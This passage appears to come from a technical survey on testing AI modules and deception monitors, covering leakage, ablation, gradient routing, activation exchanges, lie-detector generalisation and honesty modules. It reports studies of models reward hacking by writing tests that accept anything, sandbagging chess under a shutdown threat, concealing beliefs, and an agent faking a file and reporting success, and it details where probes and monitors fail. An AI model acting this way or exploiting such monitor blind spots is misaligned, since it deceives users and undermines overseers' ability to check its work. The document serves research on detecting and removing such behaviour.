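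If the answer never changes after a correction, the head may not use the concept, which is a different failure from leakage. A model can also respond well to corrections while still carrying a large surplus of information, as the next experiments show.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is often a mistake, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model restricted to a list that omits "scales" may be unable to recognise a reptile, however well it predicts the other concepts.

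He calls leakage benign if the leaked information supplies what the concept list omits about the answer, and if information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a loss on the answer the model gives after every concept is set to its true value. The head then has to use the corrected concepts, and the rest of the representation has to provide what they lack.

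His main experiment uses bird photographs with only 22 concepts. The leaky model has 22 activations with assigned concepts and 500 extra activations without them.

| | Without leakage | With benign leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| AUROC on concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

Correcting concepts also improved the leaky model's answers. The two models had their largest weights on nearly the same inputs. For a typical species, 4.3 of the top five matched, about as many as for two leak-free models with different random seeds. Without the additional loss, only 2.0 matched. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some leaky models trained without that loss hardly respond to corrections when the list is incomplete.

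The matching weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because five hundred small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The additional 26 points of accuracy must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts, so someone who read only the concepts would miss the reason for many answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts also gives only a partial explanation, and is less accurate. The point about accuracy is fair, but the leak-free model's answer follows entirely from the concepts it displays.

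Other researchers accept part of the defence. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) says that well-controlled surplus information about the answer can be useful, but that surplus information about other concepts is always undesirable. Kalampalikis and colleagues give the missing information its own channel, limit how much the model relies on it, and measure its contribution to the answer. In the biopsy example, such a channel could carry signs that the cancer has spread, and correcting the tumour grade would not change those signs.

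The defence therefore works for roles whose main purpose is an accurate final answer, such as identifying birds or assisting with a diagnosis, as long as the extra information stays separate from the concepts people correct. The problem hardly arises for a critic head, because anything in the text so far that helps predict the reward belongs in the value estimate.

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument about leakage doesn't extend to modules whose role includes leaving something out. A refusal module should respond to the harm in a request, so its output shouldn't contain information about the user's nationality, even if that information makes the module agree with the training labels more often. An honesty module that mixes what the model has represented with what a reader would guess may be right more often, but nobody could tell which of the two a given report came from. Espinosa Zarlenga considers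 the worry that leakage helps models learn misleading shortcuts legitimate, and doesn't try to refute it.

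## Switching modules off, running them alone and exchanging their activations

A person can test a module by correcting a concept it predicts and seeing what happens to the answer. Developers can run similar experiments on modules whose activations nobody can read, by switching a module off, running it without the others, or replacing its activations with those from another input. Unlike probing, these interventions test whether the rest of the system depends on the module as it should if the module performs its role.

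### Removing each module in turn

Ablation means switching off part of a model, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measuring what changes. If a module performs its designated role, ablating it should worsen performance on tasks that need the module but not on other tasks.

Testing only the first prediction can be misleading. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of removing single attention heads from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. (Attention heads move information between tokens and are unrelated to output heads such as critics.) Removing one of these heads reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 78.5% to 1.2%, but it also reduced accuracy on a set of coding problems from 68.3% to zero and on a broad test of knowledge from 68.0% to 23.2%. Of the 13 tasks, only rhyming and a test of swearing were more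 or less unaffected. Someone who tested only mathematics might have wrongly concluded that the head was specific to mathematics.

Neuroscientists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which removing A harms only task A and removing B harms only task B. Suppose a model has one module for arithmetic and another for translation, and scores 90% on both tasks. The table gives invented scores for two possible outcomes.

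| Module removed | Clean result: arithmetic | Clean result: translation | Mixed result: arithmetic | Mixed result: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 20% | 89% | 20% | 45% |
| Translation | 88% | 25% | 88% | 25% |

In the mixed result, removing the translation module seems to harm only translation. Developers discover that translation also depends on the arithmetic module only when they remove that module instead. Removing each module in turn also rules out the possibility that one task is just more fragile. If developers removed only the arithmetic module and only arithmetic suffered, the reason might be that any damage harms arithmetic first. Fragility can't explain why removing the translation module then harms translation but not arithmetic.

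Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't show what either module computes. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to compute two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs. They froze the weights and searched for the ones each sum needed. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, keeping only the first sum's weights gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1% on the other. Deleting those weights and keeping the rest gave 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. The two sets of weights were almost completely independent, even though both had learned the same operation, addition.

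### Separate parts and separate functions

Dividing a network into parts does not necessarily divide the work between them. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two groups of 100 neurons and showed each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore specialise in its own digit and pass on only whether it was odd or even, which takes a single bit.

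Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the groups and measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small output layer to name each digit, searched for the weights that each digit needed, and checked how much a group's activity depended on each digit. On the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction were present. On the second, it began to rise with more connections present, but rose little until there were fewer than about 11%. A module inside a language model usually has far more connections than this to the rest of the network, so the fact that it was designed as a separate part is weak evidence that it has a separate function.

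Conversely, a network can have separate functions even if its individual neurons do not. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. They tried to separate two tasks with nothing in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, dividing the neurons into two groups gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, because removing either group did too much damage to the other group's task.

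Saha and colleagues then looked for subspaces, sets of directions that each combine many neurons. Removing subspaces instead of neurons raised the score to 0.37 when the directions had to be perpendicular and to 0.47 when they did not. The functions were partly separable, but along directions that did not line up with single neurons, like the rotated units for brightness and size. In another type of network, even removing groups of neurons gave a score of 0.59.

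The study also found separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. This evidence is weaker because it comes from retrieving similar images and sentences, not from removing the subspaces and testing the models' behaviour.

### Gradient routing

Developers can also control which part of a network learns from which data. In ordinary training, each example can change every weight that contributed to the output. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. For an activation *h*, with loss *L* on that example, the rule is

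routed gradient = *m* × ∂*L*/∂*h*

If *m* = 1, the example changes the weights behind *h* as usual, and if *m* = 0, it can't change them through *h*. In code, the layer passes on *m* · *h* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*h*), where "stop" leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The two terms always add up to *h*, so the mask affects only learning and the model's output on the example stays the same.

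Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits. Its encoder turns 784 pixels into 32 activations, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. During training, pictures of the digits 0 to 4 updated the encoder only through the first 16 activations, and pictures of 5 to 9 only through the last 16. The researchers also penalised large activations and correlations between the two halves.

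To check the split, they trained extra "certificate" decoders, without changing the encoder, to rebuild all ten digits from one half of the code each. If the main decoder can rebuild a 3 and the certificate for the second half can't, that half probably lacks the information needed. Like any probe, a certificate can miss information that a more powerful decoder would find. The table gives the average error per pixel for the second half's certificate.

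| Training of the encoder | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, and no digits 0–4 in the training data | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Only routing and penalties together gave a clear split. The last row is the best argument for using certificates, because that encoder had never seen a digit from 0 to 4, yet its code contained enough information to rebuild them. Keeping a kind of data away from a module therefore doesn't guarantee that its activations will lack information about it.

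Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied routing to language models from the start of training. They placed small modules beside the main network in every layer. Text on a chosen topic always updated that topic's module but only sometimes updated the main network. The researchers scored each model by the share of ordinary training that would produce the same loss, so a score of 1 means the model is as good as a normally trained one.

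In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues switched on only the module for alien encounters. The model scored 0.99 on that topic but 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off. A model trained without any deadline stories scored 0.65, because a model can learn much of what it needs to write one from other stories. Ablation therefore can't be expected to reduce a skill to zero, and a realistic target is the score of a model trained without that skill's data. The same pattern appeared whichever of the four modules was on. They also removed knowledge of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in this way, and tested models with up to 5 billion parameters.

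### An adapter trained to absorb reward hacking

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues used routing to collect reward hacking in an adapter that they could then delete. Reward hacking means earning reward in ways the developers did not intend.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a game of making a target number from given numbers, such as 98 from 44, 19 and 35. The model returned its solution and the program that tested it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could hack the reward by returning a test that accepted anything, removing the rule that each number must be used once, or substituting an easier problem. The researchers' monitor detected only the first of these hacks.

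The model had two equal adapters, RETAIN and FORGET, and both were on while it answered. Each answer updated both adapters unless the monitor flagged it. A flagged answer updated only FORGET, at double strength, and still earned its full reward. With only RETAIN switched on, the researchers also trained the model on programming exercises that offered no chance to hack.

| Model | Answers with reward hacking |
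|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.7% |
| After routing, both adapters on | up to 38% |
| After routing, FORGET removed | 1.6% |
| Trained without routing, FORGET removed | about 22% |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |

Removing FORGET leaves RETAIN running alone. Ward and colleagues also ran FORGET alone and concluded that, by the end of training, the hacking came entirely from FORGET. In a version of the game that made hacking impossible, the model's solve rate with FORGET removed was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The penalty had a worse outcome because, although it eliminated the hack that the monitor could detect, the model learned to remove the rule about using each number once.

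The control trained without routing is essential because deleting an adapter removes part of what the model learned in training, which could reduce a newly learned habit even if the habit was spread over both adapters. The control had the same two adapters and trained on the same programming exercises, but every answer updated both adapters. After the researchers removed FORGET, the control solved about as many problems as the routed model but still hacked about 22% of the time. The two models differed only in routing, so routing must account for the difference in hacking.

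The evidence about where the model stored its honest skills is less complete. Unflagged answers update both adapters, so useful skills can end up in FORGET and be lost when it is removed. Ward and colleagues tested the model on other coding problems. On one set, it hacked 39.6% of the time with both adapters on and 9.9% with FORGET removed, compared with 11.5% before training. It mostly hacked by copying expected answers from the visible tests, which was impossible in the number game, so FORGET had learned something more general than one trick. But with four prompts that differed more from those in training, FORGET hardly affected hacking, and removing it lowered performance by 3 to 7 points, a sign that it held some useful skills.

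The method also depends on what share of the hacks the monitor catches. In one toy task, a much smaller model earned extra reward for adding words such as "indeed" or "actually" to its sums. When the researchers swapped the words the monitor caught with those it missed, the model hacked about 60% of the time even after they removed FORGET. The same swap did little harm in two other tasks, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks.

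In a further experiment, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with routing and a control without it on a fixed set of coding transcripts, half of which contained hacks. When a prompt told the trained models to hack, the routed model never did, while the control hacked on about 80% of the tasks. Without that prompt, both hacked on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, and the control solved more tasks. Routing therefore showed a clear benefit only when the models were told to hack. These results come from one training run per method.

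Ward and colleagues also found that typical adapters, made of two thin matrices, separated the behaviours less well than the RETAIN and FORGET adapters, which each had their own neurons. Two typical adapters modify the same weight matrix, so training on an unflagged answer tends to change both in similar ways.

### Exchanging activations between inputs

Ablation can show that a system needs a module, but an interchange intervention tests more precisely what the module contributes. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and one module's role is to add the first two. Developers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the module's activations with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the module performs its role, it supplies 9 instead of 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the module carries only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network ignores the module,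 the output should still be 6.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, measure the share of such exchanges that give the output the role predicts. They illustrate it with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two units:

*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂  *h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.50*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer for all four possible input pairs. The role of *h*₁ is to represent the first input, and the role of *h*₂ is to represent the second.

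Replacing *h*₁ on the input (1, 1) with its value from (1, 0) should leave the output "true", because the first input is 1 in both cases. But *h*₁ also depends slightly on the second input, so it falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The sum falls from 1.05 to exactly 1, and the output becomes "false". With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units, there are 32 possible exchanges. Six give the wrong output, so the network scores 81.25% even though it is correct on every input when nothing is exchanged.

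Geiger and colleagues turn the same test into a training method. After each exchange, the loss compares the network's output with the output expected from the module's role, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. In the small example, a single update corrected all 32 exchanges. On three larger tasks, using images, navigation commands and sentence meaning, networks trained this way generalised better than networks trained with the same role descriptions in two other ways.

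If this loss is zero for every possible pair of inputs, the network is guaranteed to have the intended causal structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) relies on this guarantee in a model for people with type 1 diabetes. However, researchers can test only a sample of pairs, and the loss rarely reaches zero. Even a perfect score on exchanges doesn't rule out leakage. In the small network, each unit still contains 0.05 of the wrong input after the update, but this is no longer enough to change the output.

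Exchanging activations requires controls as much as ablation does. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) studies a language model in which four modules write to a shared workspace, and learned weights set how much each contributes. The researchers copied what the modules had written for one input into the run on another. They counted how often the predicted answer would appear by chance, and checked that putting the original contents back restored the original answer.

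They also trained a version with fixed, equal weights. Transplants in this version produced the predicted answer in 341 to 365 of 512 cases, compared with 342 to 361 in the version with learned weights. The transplants show that the model uses the contents of the workspace, but not that it needs learned weights to use them. The learned weights did concentrate the relevant information in a single write to the workspace.

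### Redundancy and refitting the probe

Networks often store the same information more than once, so developers may learn little from removing one copy. *Refit the Probe* gives a minimal example in which two activations hold the same value, *h* = (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first. Deleting the first leaves (0, *y*). The model then fails if later layers use the first activation, even though *y* is still there, but its output stays the same if they use the second, even though it depends on *y*. Neither result shows whether the model needs the information.

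The remedy is to train a new probe after the removal. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the information was never removed. In the paper, after the one direction that a probe used was deleted, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 runs.

A proper test of necessity has to remove more than one direction. The author deleted a probe's direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 directions were gone. In two tasks that involve tracking a changing state, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was deleted. With the larger set deleted, they lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type. They lost at most 3.9% when random sets of the same size were deleted, so the damage did not come just from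 the number of directions deleted.

On a third task, counting open brackets, deleting the random sets did far more damage. The layers had only 128 activations, and deleting 100 random directions reduced accuracy by 31% to 64%. Comparing smaller sets of 32 directions separated the two effects better for most network types. Even when it is complete, this kind of deletion removes only information that a linear probe can detect.

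### Damage from unnatural activations

Removing a module can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage may be unrelated to the module's role. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to a small set of neurons in a 0.7-billion-parameter language model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the neurons were not specific to virology.

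The researchers then trained the damaged model briefly on general text, and then on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. After this training, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above on general text. The retraining revealed an effect specific to virology, but it also changed the model, so the second result reflects both the removal and the retraining.

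A better precaution is to practise removing modules during training. Roland and colleagues often trained the main network with the extra modules switched off, and Ward and colleagues' programming exercises served the same purpose for RETAIN. Without this practice, performance after removal was not significantly different in the number game, but it fell almost to zero in two of their six toy tasks.

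Exchanging activations can also create unnatural combinations, which no real input produces. In the small network with two inputs, every failed exchange did this, including the one that combined *h*₁ = 0.45 with *h*₂ = 0.55. That network is right on every possible input, so these failures cannot affect its ordinary behaviour. In a large model, nobody can check every input, so a failed exchange may mean that the model would fail on an untested input, or it may be an artefact of the exchange.

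A successful exchange can also mislead. According to *Refit the Probe*, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a subspace can alter the output in the predicted way through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The model then behaves as though the subspace had its supposed role.

Finally, a removed skill may return with further training. Roland and colleagues tested this by training their models on about half a million tokens on each removed topic. The models resisted recovery about as well as models that had never seen the topic, and much better than models from which researchers had tried to erase it after training. Some recovery does not prove that the removal failed, because even a model that had never seen the topic would partly learn it with enough new data. Much faster recovery than in such a model suggests that the knowledge was still stored elsewhere.

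## Testing a monitor on kinds of deception absent from its training

Switching a module off or exchanging its activations shows how it works on inputs that developers already have. A deception monitor also has to catch lies unlike any that its developers collected. Developers can estimate how well it will do this by leaving whole kinds of lies out of its training and testing it on them. In published tests, detectors that were almost perfect on familiar lies usually did much worse on new ones. The drop is harder to explain than to measure, because researchers often can't be sure which of their test cases are lies.

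### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually shuffle their labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. A monitor that relies on a shortcut like the agreement detector's passes this test, because both parts contain the same mixture of cases.

A random split can also hide a failure on cases that are already in the data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a lie detector on held-out answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers had told the model to deceive in most of the deceptive answers, but in 271 of the 2,979 it deceived without being told to. Developers most need to catch these uninstructed lies, yet two versions of the detector scored only 0.54 and 0.61 on them. This failure barely lowers the overall score, because a detector that ranks 91% of lies perfectly and the other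 9% at random still has an AUROC of about 0.95.

Holding out whole kinds of lie avoids both problems, but the result needs a baseline. A fine-tuned detector starts as a language model that already has some ability to recognise lies, so if it scores 0.75 on a new kind, it may have scored nearly that before training. Researchers therefore also test a prompted baseline, where they ask a model with no extra training whether the assistant in a transcript lied.

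### Twelve ways to make a model lie

Hopkins and colleagues made both comparisons. They built 12 settings that push models to contradict the answers they give when asked neutrally, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. The lies fall into several broad kinds.

| Kind of lie | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual lie | A model acting as a family's publicist denies a criminal conviction that it confirms to someone who asks plainly |
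| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | A model picks a weaker chess move because its prompt threatens shutdown if it plays too well |
| Unfaithful reasoning | A model chooses an answer because a star marks it, then gives an explanation that never mentions the star |
| Sycophancy | A model abandons its stated view to agree with the user |
| Role-play | A model playing a company spokesperson blames a drug recall on packaging instead of contamination |

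The team then trained adapters on Google's Gemma 3 models to give a one-letter answer to questions such as "Did you lie?" They trained each detector on half the kinds of deception, using equal numbers of lies and truths. On those kinds, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the kinds left out of training, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the prompted baseline. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mixture of lies closed the gap between the trained and untrained kinds.

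Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie could barely detect sandbagging, except that one trained on models that denied an ability involving ASCII characters also worked well on the chess games, where models again pretended to be less able than they were. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, even though in both cases the model contradicts something it says elsewhere.

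A detector that had learned to recognize when the model contradicts its own belief should have transferred between those two settings. Hopkins and colleagues infer that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting, such as agreement or a claim of inability. The pattern fits this explanation well, but the evidence is indirect because they did not examine what the detectors computed internally.

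Larger models did much better without any training. Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 from prompting alone, while small models were near chance. A developer should therefore try prompting a larger model before training a small detector. Models of every size were better at judging whether another AI had lied than whether they had lied themselves. The near-perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, because in the debate settings the system prompt openly told the model to lie, which gives the answer away to any reader who sees it. OpenAI's GPT-5 also supplied the final labels, so a high score partly measures how far two language models agree about what a lie is.

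### The same pattern in probes

Most other evidence comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. It includes responses from models that lie on instruction, hide what they know about the user, or deny having dangerous knowledge. The original study found that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

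Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes only on the setting in which a prompt instructs the model to deceive. The probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on others. On multiple-choice questions where the model lies because of a harmful context, probes on two models scored 0.49 and 0.47. Beyond about 560 training examples, more data of the same kind kept raising scores on familiar lies but slightly lowered scores on new ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes transferred best to a persuasion game whose prompts can also tell the model to lie, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect the instruction.

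A detector can even rate a new kind of lie as less deceptive than an honest answer. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested six kinds of probe in four settings, and the probes' average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.48. On models that denied having dangerous knowledge, a standard linear probe scored about 0.13, which means it ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about 87% of the time. This may be because polite denials resemble the honest, harmless answers in the training data, but the study didn't test that explanation.

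Moustafa and colleagues trained a fresh probe within each setting, and these probes averaged 0.93. The activations therefore contained enough information to predict the labels, though the fresh probes may have used a shortcut too.

There is some evidence that several kinds of deception share a signal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes aimed at 16 types, and only half of the probes ranked among the top three at detecting their own type. Many different probes detected types such as evasion and hoaxes. A monitor that combined several probes might use this shared signal, but it would still need testing on types that none of its probes had trained on.

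### Could the labels be wrong instead?

A perfect lie detector would also score badly if the labels were wrong. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled answers using signs such as whether the model changed its answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed these labels using the background information for each case, it changed about 25% of them. It changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when it is presented as the model's own. A model that is unsure may change its answer at random when the prompt changes, and the original rule labelled any such change as sycophancy if it moved towards the user's opinion.

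The reviewed labels are also uncertain. A human annotator checked only about ten examples of each kind, and GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 60% to 100% of them, depending on the kind.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that better checking alone won't solve this. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an answer as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and is trying to do, and the same words can have very different causes.

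Deception doesn't require planning, as a stick insect's camouflage shows, and behaviour alone may not reveal whether planning was involved. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalised mentioning nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or may just have acquired a habit. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

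Role-play creates a second difficulty, because a model that plays a liar on request may not intend to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one may be sincere.

Hopkins and colleagues draw on this argument for two of their three explanations of poor transfer. Some of their "lies" may be reflexes, and some may be sincere statements by a model whose beliefs changed with its role. The third explanation is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When it follows a star and then explains its choice, the process that writes the explanation may contain no information about the star. The detector then can't infer the correct label from the model's knowledge, so training can teach it only what such cases look like.

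Wrong labels alone could lower a perfect detector's AUROC to 0.75, the top of the range that Hopkins and colleagues found on new kinds of deception. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of lies and truths, and a quarter of the labels are wrong at random. If we pick one answer labelled as a lie and one labelled as a truth, both labels are right 56% of the time, and the detector ranks the pair correctly. Exactly one label is wrong 37.5% of the time. The answers are then both lies or both truths, so the detector's ranking matches the labels by chance in half of these pairs. Its AUROC is therefore 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

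Random label errors can't be the main cause, however, because they would also have limited the score on the trained kinds, which reached 0.95. Qwen3-235B also couldn't have reproduced randomly wrong labels almost perfectly. Systematic errors are a more serious possibility. A detector could learn the pattern of errors in one kind of case, do well there, and fail on another kind where the labels have different errors.

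In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first tried to check what the models believed. They trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. One model denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly, but used feminine forms for the user when translating a first-person sentence into French.

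Three detectors that used activations or token probabilities had balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The detectors did poorly on the trained models even with better labels, so bad labels are unlikely to explain all the poor transfer in other studies.

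A prompted model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the cases. Smith and colleagues accept labels based on written reasoning for current models, but warn that these labels may not remain reliable.

### Honest cases that look like lies

Testing a detector on new kinds of lies mostly shows what it misses. To find what it wrongly flags, developers can build matched honest cases, which keep the feature they suspect it relies on but remove the deception. For example, if they suspect that it detects false sentences, the honest cases should contain false sentences that don't mislead anyone.

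Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this for two published deception probes. One had been trained on facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. In one original scenario, a student might tell a teacher, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In the matched case, an actor is rehearsing the same sentence as a line, so the model is openly reciting it.

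| Honest case | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, recitation | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the other |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% |

The first row is strong evidence that these probes react to falsehood, role-play or talk of deception rather than to an attempt to deceive. The last row is less informative than it looks because, in one published example, the alien correctly names Russia as a very large country, so the sentence contains no falsehood to detect. Translation may also weaken the cue. Matched cases need to be checked to confirm that the suspected feature is still present.

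Another method is to put true and false answers in the same context. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. At first, every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

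They also tested whether the probes were detecting obedience to instructions rather than truth. In one example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The response "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth breaks the instruction |
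|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third probe passed the test that used shared prompts but almost always rated a wrong answer that followed instructions as more truthful than a right answer that disobeyed them. A developer who had controlled only for the prompt would have missed this failure.

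Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe themselves. They trained it partly on questions whose true answer disobeys the prompt, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive, because it had not trained on any of the characters. But on another model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the team's tests for known shortcuts and scored only 0.171 with shared prompts, so it must have relied on something the researchers had not identified.

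*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that some other safety classifiers had learned a similar shortcut, treating the wording of refusals as a sign of safety.

The two sets of tests label characters' false statements differently. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest because nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther's claims as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant and could still mislead a user. A probe that flagged both characters would fail the first test and pass the second. Developers therefore have to decide whether the monitor's role is to detect an intention to deceive or statements the model would normally reject, and label training and test cases accordingly.

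### Labels from a record of events

When an agent acts on a user's behalf, developers can compare what it reports with what it did, which avoids much of the argument about its intentions. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents 477 simulated office and household tasks that put an agent under pressure, each paired with a version without the pressure. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own file under the original name, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. This counts as deception because the agent hid its failure instead of admitting it, whether by plan or by habit.

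The labels still depend on a language model that compares each report with the record, but a person can check the model's decisions against the same record. Using these labels narrows the monitor's role to flagging misleading reports about the task, so a high score wouldn't show that it detects hidden goals.

A probe for false claims in these reports had an AUROC of 0.979. When Zhang and colleagues set its threshold to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary turns, it caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. An agent may take dozens of turns per task, so even a 1% rate could produce many false alarms. Developers should therefore report both a monitor's AUROC and how many lies it catches at a false-alarm rate they could tolerate.

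A threshold that works on familiar lies may also be wrong for new ones. One of the probes Cooney and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.75 on the models with concealed beliefs, meaning it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. At the threshold its developers would have used, its balanced accuracy was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5.

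## Testing whether an honesty module reads the model or only the text

Developers can check an agent's report against a record of events only if that record exists. There is no record of why a model chose an answer or what it left out, so developers train honesty modules to make the model report these things itself.

### Three designs

The simplest design adds a second output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers the user and then, on request, writes a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, the answer is rewarded for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, while a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession's reward never affects the answer's,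 so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated. But both outputs come from the same weights, so training the confessions could also change the answers.

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the honest reporter, called the honest persona, in an adapter. The adapter is off while the model answers. It then comes on, and a special marker and a short instruction prompt the model to review the answer, for example for flattery. The review ends in "pass" or "fail". The training loss is the usual negative log-probability of each token in a target review.

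Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the target reviews. The team collected answers under two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged the fault in question, and told Claude which prompt produced each answer. This gave Claude information that an outside reader would lack.

In the third design, a second model describes the first one's activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run a target model on some text and save its activations. They then insert these into the prompt of a describer, a copy of the target with a trained adapter. Where the describer's own activation at a placeholder token is *h* and the saved one is *v*, the new activation is

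*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The bars mean length, so the inserted activation is always as long as the one already there. The describer then answers a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" and is trained on the right answer with the same kind of loss. The roughly one million training examples included yes-or-no classifications, predictions of neighbouring words and questions about system prompts.

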